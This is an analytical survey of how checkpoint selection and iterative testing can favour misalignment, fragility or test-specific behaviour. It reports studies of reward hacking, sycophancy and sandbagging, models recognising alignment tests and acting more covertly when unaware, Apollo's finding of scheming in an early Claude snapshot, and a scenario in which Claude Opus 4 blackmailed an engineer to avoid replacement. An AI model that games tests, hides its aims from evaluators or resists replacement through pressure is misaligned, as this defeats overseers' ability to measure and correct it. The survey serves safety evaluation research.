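Whether selection makes an unwanted trait more common depends on how the trait relates to the score. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) proves this for independent candidates. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a candidate with score $s$ has the trait. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the top scorer is at least as likely to have the trait as a random candidate, and adding candidates never lowers that probability. If $\eta$ never rises, the opposite holds. If $\eta$ is constant, selection has no effect on the probability, however many candidates there are.

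For example, suppose 10% of checkpoints have a trait, and scores otherwise follow the same bell curve:

| Effect of the trait on the score | Random checkpoint | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by one standard deviation | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Lowers it by one standard deviation | 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The same trait can therefore spread or disappear depending on the test. In the arithmetic experiment, a model that always follows hints and a model that can do the sums would both score perfectly on a test whose hints are always right. On a test without hints, the model that can do the sums would score much higher, since the model trained without hints got 99% of such questions right.

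*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies similar reasoning to what a model is trying to achieve. It defines selection as everything that determines which tendencies influence a deployed model, including developers repeatedly adjusting their training against held-out evaluations. A model that tries to get itself deployed would do well on whatever evaluation it believes determines deployment, so $\eta$ would rise for that trait on almost any test the model recognized. But some candidate would first need that motivation and the skill to act on it.

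#### A test of the condition

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested the condition on language models with faults they had deliberately trained in. They used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four kinds of fault:

- reward hacking, such as writing code that passes only the known test cases
- sycophancy, measured by whether the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a maths problem
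- emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on, for example, risky financial advice leads to broader misbehaviour
- reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

Each faulty model then wrote answers to new prompts, and the researchers turned these into training examples in several ways. In one, the model wrote three answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest model confidence. In another, the model revised its own draft. The researchers then trained the model on these examples and measured the fault again.

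| Fault | Runs | Share in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% |
| Misleading cue | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

Selection doesn't explain most of these changes. In most cases, the share of faulty answers differed by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, so picking the top scorer should have had little effect. In one reward-hacking experiment that varied the number of candidates, using a single answer with no selection reduced the fault about as much as using any larger number, or more. The researchers conclude that training on the model's own answers changed its behaviour, mostly regardless of which answers the method picked.

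Sycophancy may be an exception. Training on one answer per prompt, without any scoring, changed it by only −0.7 points, while keeping the most confident of three answers raised it by 4.2 points. Choosing answers with a separate reward model also increased sycophancy, though it reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment. Africa and Mani therefore blame selection and scoring for the increase. But revising a single draft, which involves no choice between candidates, raised sycophancy by 7.8 points, more than picking the most confident answer did. The increase was also concentrated in models without instruction tuning. In the Llama models, it averaged 19.8 points without that tuning and about zero with it.

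The study selected training examples, not checkpoints, and gradient descent, which could amplify a small bias, followed each selection. Its results therefore can't show how often choosing a checkpoint makes a fault more common. Developers can still apply the diagnostic to checkpoints by measuring a trait in all the saved ones with a separate test and plotting it against the selection score.

Such a plot needs careful reading, because scores and unwanted traits can both grow during training. Reward-seeking in the o3 run, for example, trended upwards from early to late checkpoints. If the score also rises, choosing by score will favour checkpoints with more of the trait than a random pick would. That might still be no worse than keeping the last checkpoint, which could have the most of the trait. Comparing checkpoints from the same stage of several runs separates the effect of the score from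 the effect of training time.

### When results shape the next run

The limits on a single choice stop applying once developers use the results to decide what to train next. Suppose they save 20 checkpoints, continue training from the best one, and repeat this until they have done ten rounds. Each round can apply 3 bits of optimization pressure, so ten rounds can apply about 30. A single choice would need about 2 billion candidates to apply that much. The limit for rare traits disappears too, because a trait that no checkpoint had in one round can arise in the next and then be selected.

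Redesigning the reward, the data or the prompts after each test has a similar effect, even if every run starts from the original model. Information from each test reaches the next run through the developers' choices rather than through the weights.

It also makes the test scores less reliable. Russo and Zou show that the information an analyst gains about a dataset's noise adds up over successive questions. If the analyst compares 100 fixed candidates, the highest score is too high by at most about 3 standard errors. If each question depends on the previous answers, the error can grow with the square root of the number of questions, which is 10 for 100 questions. This is a worst case, like the leaderboard attack described earlier. Adding suitable random noise to every reported result slows the growth to the fourth root but makes each result less precise.

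When developers redesign training after a model fails a safety test, the effect depends on whether the redesign removes the fault or only the symptom. Anthropic reports that tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found reward hacking on coding tasks, and that changes to the training partly fixed it. The essay recommends looking for the cause in training logs, data and earlier checkpoints before changing anything.

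Suppose again that 90% of aligned models pass the test, and that 10% of models are aligned. If a redesign raises the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 30% and changes nothing else, the probability that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 25%. If the redesign also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%, that probability rises to 56%, so the change was worthwhile even though it weakened the test.

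The pass alone doesn't show which of these happened. A second test can help if it played no part in the redesign and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If it has the first test's original error rates of 10%, passing it too would raise the 25% to 75% and the 56% to 92%.

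## Does choosing by evaluation score favour fragile or test-specific behaviour?

Choosing by evaluation score favours fragile or test-specific behaviour only when that behaviour raises the score. A fragile policy scores well as tested but fails after small changes to its weights, inputs or environment. Test-specific behaviour raises the score on a particular test without improving performance in actual use. Experiments on simulated robots show that a high average return gives little assurance that a policy isn't fragile. Experiments on language models show that late checkpoints can be more likely than early ones to recognise tests, but the claim that choosing by score adds to this rests mostly on argument.

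### How often does one more update ruin a policy?

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured fragility by giving saved checkpoints one more update. They trained PPO, SAC and TD3 on simulated robots, with 20 seeds per algorithm, and took ten checkpoints from each run, for a total of 600 policies. They then made 1,000 copies of each policy, updated each copy once with different data, and ran it for one episode. The simulator and the tested policies were deterministic, and all episodes began in the same state, so any difference in return came from the update.

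Their main measure is the left-tail probability. If $Y$ is the return after one update, it is

$$\mathrm{LTP} = P\big[\,0 \le Y < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mode}(Y)\,\big],$$

where the mode is the most common return. If most updates leave a robot earning about 4,000 points, the left-tail probability is the share of updates that leave it with less than 2,000.

Policies with similar average returns differed widely on this measure, from never failing after an update to failing after as many as one update in ten. A successful and a failing copy of the same policy usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one suddenly made a misstep. The two-legged walker then fell over. The running robot got stuck in a position that earned almost no reward, though it sometimes recovered.

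This matters most if training will continue, because a robot's weights normally don't change while it is in use. Rahn and colleagues suggest that a policy so close to failure may also cope badly with small changes in its surroundings, such as moving from a simulator to a real robot. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### When does a high score favour a fragile policy?

In a hypothetical example, a walking robot could have one of three policies. The cautious policy scores 3,500 points, and no small update changes that. The risky policy scores 4,000, but one update in ten makes the robot fall early and score 500. The collapsed policy always scores 500.

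| Policy | Return now | Average after one update | Left-tail probability | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3,500 | 3,500 | 0% | 3,500 |
| Risky | 4,000 | 3,650 | 10% | 500 |
| Collapsed | 500 | 500 | 0% | 500 |

The usual method scores only the saved weights, so it picks the risky gait. It would do so even if one update in five caused a fall, which would lower the average return after an update to 3,300, below the cautious gait's. Choosing by return favours fragility in cases like this, where the riskier gait is faster.

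Choosing the policy with the lowest left-tail probability wouldn't solve the problem, because the collapsed policy ties for the lowest. Its usual return is already so low that it can't fall by half. Rahn and colleagues therefore prefer the average of the worst tenth of returns, which is high only for a policy whose returns are both high and steady.

Their evidence suggests that choosing by return is closer to neutral overall. When they ranked their policies by average return after an update, the ranking was only weakly related to left-tail probability. But they also show two hopping robots with similar returns and different gaits. One had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but often failed, and the other had a slower, upright gait that was very stable. They found similar pairs on other robots. These pairs show that speed and fragility can go together, but not how often they do. The ranking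 also used averages over 1,000 updated copies, which already include some of the failures that an ordinary score misses.

Choosing by score helps when the alternative is a policy that has already collapsed, because the chosen policy can at least do the task, though it may be fragile. Li and colleagues note that their selection rule allows a method that deteriorates late in training to be judged by an earlier checkpoint.

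The training method also affects fragility, often without a visible effect on returns. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, compared versions of PPO on four simulated robots, with ten seeds each. One version, based on a method by Rahn and colleagues, rejects updates that worsen the lower tail of returns. Another uses a critic that predicts a whole distribution of returns, and lowers the advantage where that distribution has heavy tails. The table gives the standard deviation of returns after one update:

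| Task | Ordinary PPO | Rejecting updates | Penalizing heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2d | 799 | 643 | 196 |

On Walker2d, the penalty cut the spread by 75% while evaluation returns stayed comparable, so someone comparing only returns would have missed most of the difference. On HalfCheetah, both remedies made the spread wider. It is also unclear why the penalty works. Jabs and colleagues define it as depending only on the state, so it lowers the advantage of every action in that state equally, and such a shift normally cancels out on average.

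Scoring perturbed copies during training, as evolution strategies do, may produce sturdier policies. These methods add random noise to a policy's weights, test the noisy copies and move the weights towards the better ones. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how far the weights can move before half of 64 perturbed copies fail at a task the policy had solved. Policies from evolution strategies tolerated weight changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the criterion. The comparison counts only checkpoints that had solved their task, which excluded 27% of PPO's. The two methods also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring perturbed copies.

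### Equal scores and unequal models

Models with the same score can also differ in how well they handle new inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The score then can't determine which of these models a developer gets, so the model's other properties depend on arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

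*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) summarizes experiments in which researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. All 50 did almost equally well on the standard ImageNet test. But on some tests with corrupted images, such as blurred or pixelated ones, accuracy varied between models by orders of magnitude more than it had on clean images, and a model that did well on one kind of corruption could do badly on another.

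Medical models showed the same problem. Systems for detecting eye disease varied more than expected on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Systems for recognizing skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy for particular skin types depended on the seed.

These experiments used supervised learning and compared separately trained models, not checkpoints from one run. They show that choosing by the standard score can be neutral with respect to robustness, because picking the top scorer among models with nearly equal scores is close to picking at random. But if 30% of those models fail with a new camera, the chosen one still has about a 30% chance of failing.

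*A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to balance on one leg and saved hundreds of checkpoints. Training reward levelled off and had almost no correlation with success in a second simulator, where neighbouring checkpoints often performed very differently. The researchers tested every checkpoint in the second simulator under noisy conditions and chose the best, which was neither the last checkpoint nor the one with the highest reward.

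The chosen checkpoint then balanced on a real robot through several movements. This is encouraging for selection under changed conditions, but the real trials used only that checkpoint, so they don't show how the rejected ones would have done. Some of the swings between neighbouring checkpoints may also have been luck.

How well a selection rule works can also depend on the evaluation data. Kim and colleagues scored robot checkpoints against recordings of successful attempts, some from demonstrations and some from trained policies. Several of the older scoring methods ranked the checkpoints much less accurately when the source of the recordings changed.

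### Do later checkpoints recognize tests?

A language model can pass a safety test by recognizing it as a test, and this skill need not affect how it behaves in ordinary use. In March 2026, OpenAI described how this recognition grew during part of o3's training, before any safety training. The researchers gave early and late checkpoints a set of alignment tests, including one in which the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. The share of answers in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that this might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no such tests.

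On capability tests, the share stayed at zero throughout. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a broader habit of reasoning about graders, monitors or rewards that the scenario doesn't mention. Metagaming grew on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the growth, because metagaming became more common in the log test while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

These figures cover only what the model wrote. It may have noticed tests without saying so, and any increase may only mean that it started writing down more of what it noticed. More awareness also did not mean better behaviour in this run, since a model that recognizes a test can still guess wrongly what the test rewards. In one test, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated with no significant net change, and in many others it rose or stayed high.

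Other experiments show that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour. Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes work in which Apollo Research and OpenAI edited a model's reasoning partway through. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and less often when they inserted such remarks from other transcripts. The effect was partial, perhaps because removing the remarks did not remove awareness that the model had not written down.

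Selection could favour checkpoints that notice when they are being tested. Suppose two checkpoints misbehave in 30% of cases when they don't suspect a test and in 10% when they do. During evaluation, one suspects a test 2% of the time and the other 20.6% of the time. Their measured rates of misbehaviour would be 29.6% and 25.9%, so the second would look 3.7 points better even if both misbehave in 30% of ordinary cases. With many answers per checkpoint, a developer who chose the lowest rate would tend to keep the second.

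Nobody has shown a real case where choosing by score favoured a more aware checkpoint. This wouldn't happen if developers chose by a capability score that awareness doesn't affect, though they might still end up with a more aware checkpoint by picking a late one.

Later training can make test scores even harder to interpret. OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the o3 model it released:

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
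|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming on a quiz | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The log result looks excellent, but it could mean either that the released model acts well for the right reasons or that it has learned to think about oversight without writing it down. OpenAI is working on ways to distinguish between these explanations.

### Testing snapshots until one passes

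The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 led to a dispute over how much weight to give a passed test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes testing many "snapshots", or checkpoints, throughout training. Testers reported their findings to the training team, which then tried to correct the faults. For example, early candidates readily followed instructions to plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic considered this largely fixed after several rounds of changes, including restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out.

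A critic argued that if the company keeps training and testing until the results look good, the model it releases will pass whether or not it is safe. The model could pass because it hides its aims during tests, because it behaves well only in situations like those in the tests, or because that snapshot got lucky.

Choosing by score can select a snapshot that passed by luck. Suppose each of 20 snapshots misbehaves in 10% of situations, and the company releases one that doesn't misbehave in a test of 20 situations. Each snapshot has a 12% chance of passing. If their failures are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one passes, and that one would still misbehave in 10% of new situations. Snapshots from the same run tend to fail in the same situations, which makes it less likely that any of them passes by luck.

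Anthropic researchers who had worked on the assessment replied that this didn't describe their process well, because they had relied mostly on adaptive methods, which search for new situations that make the model misbehave. They also said the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. One of them didn't think the company had iterated very hard against the assessment, but accepted that the critic's description fitted some behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests. The same researcher conceded that adaptive testing only delays the problem, since a company could keep changing a model until its best search methods found nothing, and that result would be weak evidence for the same reasons.

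The system card supports the reply on an important point, since it reports that the released model still did badly on some tests. In one contrived scenario, an engineer planned to replace the model with a more capable one that shared its values, and the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. A company that kept going until the model passed every test would not have published that figure. The charge applies better to individual faults that the company did correct repeatedly, such as obeying harmful instructions. Finding the missing dataset makes that correction more convincing, because it points to a cause. Without a known cause, repeated failures would also suggest that the training method might not work, as in the earlier example of two possible worlds.

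Testing many snapshots might also help catch a model that hides its aims, because the model would probably have been clumsier at hiding them earlier in training. One of the researchers found this somewhat reassuring. The argument fails if the aims appear only after the model has learned to hide them.

Outside testing was the weakest part of the evaluation. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which it later corrected. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, only results from its own similar scenarios.

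Testing many snapshots is easier to defend when the tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons. Different snapshots did best in different areas, and Anthropic included all their scores in its capability report. Judging the model by the highest of these scores is cautious, because a score raised by luck makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

#### What changed in 2026

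Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the model's system card, Anthropic added a new 24-hour alignment test before staff could use the model in agentic tools. Testers ran about 12 kinds of assessment in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. This is a direct example of a model passing its tests and then behaving worse in use, though a single case can't show how often such tests miss problems.

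In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR's outside testing agreed with Anthropic's own assessment of how far the model could speed up AI research. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. After a company rejects a model, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could judge a later model's passing result only if they knew how many candidates the company had tested and which tests had influenced the changes.

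### Selection across generations

Selection may also act across generations, because companies build new models from the data, designs and weights of successful old ones. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this in a simulated population of very simple models. Each model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how much it helps on an alignment test and another for how much good it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it helps on the test but does harm, regardless of intent.

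In the simplest version, the two numbers follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation $\rho$. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi},$$

which is 25% when the test says nothing about real value, 10% when $\rho = 0.8$ and zero when $\rho = 1$. Models with higher test scores have more descendants, which inherit their beliefs.

With $\rho = 0$, the deceptive share rose to about 35% on average over 50 simulations, but the average real value hardly changed. Selection had made beliefs of all kinds more test-friendly, and about half of those happened to be harmful. With $\rho = 1$, no deceptive beliefs remained. The strength of selection made little difference to either outcome.

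A more complex version draws beliefs from three clusters, one of them deceptive. When that cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, the final deceptive share was 32%. These figures measure different things, because the other clusters also contain some beliefs that help on the test and do harm, though Eicher finds the result troubling. When descendants could also acquire new beliefs at random, test scores rose by 38% under strong selection, while real value stayed slightly negative.

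Improving the test reduced the deceptive share by 4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Replacing old questions with new ones aimed at common deceptive beliefs reduced real value when it was the only change. Combining a steadily improving test, new questions and random changes in the models worked best. This combination cut the deceptive share by 9 points and raised real value, with no significant change in test scores.

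The simulation is best read as a numerical illustration of an argument. Eicher chose the correlation $\rho$ between test results and real value, and that choice largely determines the outcome. The simulation also assumes that beliefs act independently, that their effects add up, and that no model reasons about the test. Real models meet none of these assumptions, and nobody has measured $\rho$ for an actual alignment test.

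### Fresh tests, outside testers and deliberate disturbances

A held-out release test, which a company runs only on its final candidate, is good at catching a snapshot that scored well by luck. In the example of 20 snapshots, the lucky one would have only a 12% chance of passing a test of 20 new situations. But developers need new situations after each failure, because a reused test is no longer held out. The Anthropic researchers said they had not reserved any tests in this way for Claude Opus 4, though they gave more weight to tests that had influenced training less.

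Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse how quickly a private test wears out. They prove that if a developer knows exactly which tasks will count, a test covering only some important tasks can't be relied on to reward good performance on the rest. Drawing the tasks at random in secret gives the developer a reason to prepare broadly. But each round reveals some tasks. For a developer who starts with an accurate idea of what matters to society, the loss from specializing is at most

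$$4B\,\frac{m}{m+N},$$

where $N$ is the number of possible tasks, $m$ is the number revealed so far, and $B$ is the largest difference in score that any task can produce between two models. With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 revealed per release, the fraction is 2% after one release, 17% after ten and 50% after fifty. Revealing fewer tasks slows the loss but makes each score noisier. To recover, evaluators have to keep adding kinds of task that the old test had missed.

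Keeping a test secret protects against developers tailoring a model to it, but the model may still detect that the situations are artificial, even if they are new to it. Outside testers help if they use different methods, but they need access to the final model, which Apollo didn't have for Claude Opus 4. Monitoring real use avoids artificial situations, but it reveals faults only after they occur, and a model may also infer that it is being monitored.

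Perturbation tests address fragility more directly. For a robot policy, a test might add noise to the weights, change the floor friction or alter the sensor readings, then select the checkpoint with the best average over its worst results. TD7 judges a policy by its worst episode, which is only a partial substitute because it doesn't perturb the weights. Rare failures also take many trials to find. If a policy fails after 10% of small changes, 20 trials have an 88% chance of revealing the problem. If it fails after 1% of them, 20 trials have only an 18% chance, and a 95% chance takes about 300 trials.

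A fragile checkpoint may be repairable. Rahn and colleagues continued training some fragile checkpoints with TD3 for 40 steps, rejecting any update that made the worst tenth of later returns clearly worse. This reduced left-tail probability more than ordinary training did. They also blended the weights of pairs of policies in varying proportions. Blends of policies from the same run rarely collapsed, and did so far less often than blends from different runs. This suggests that averaging checkpoints from one run may be safer than it seems, at least for these robots.

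The corresponding test for a language model changes a detail that should not affect how a well-behaved model behaves. OpenAI did this with two versions of its quiz. A high score would block the model's release in the usual version, and a low score would block it in the other. The model's reasoning about being evaluated grew during training only in the usual version, where it had a reason to underperform. The grader gap described earlier relies on the same kind of comparison. Comparing paired versions can reveal behaviour that a single score hides, but if developers start choosing checkpoints by the difference between the versions, that difference also becomes a selection score, and they will need new pairs to check the chosen checkpoint.
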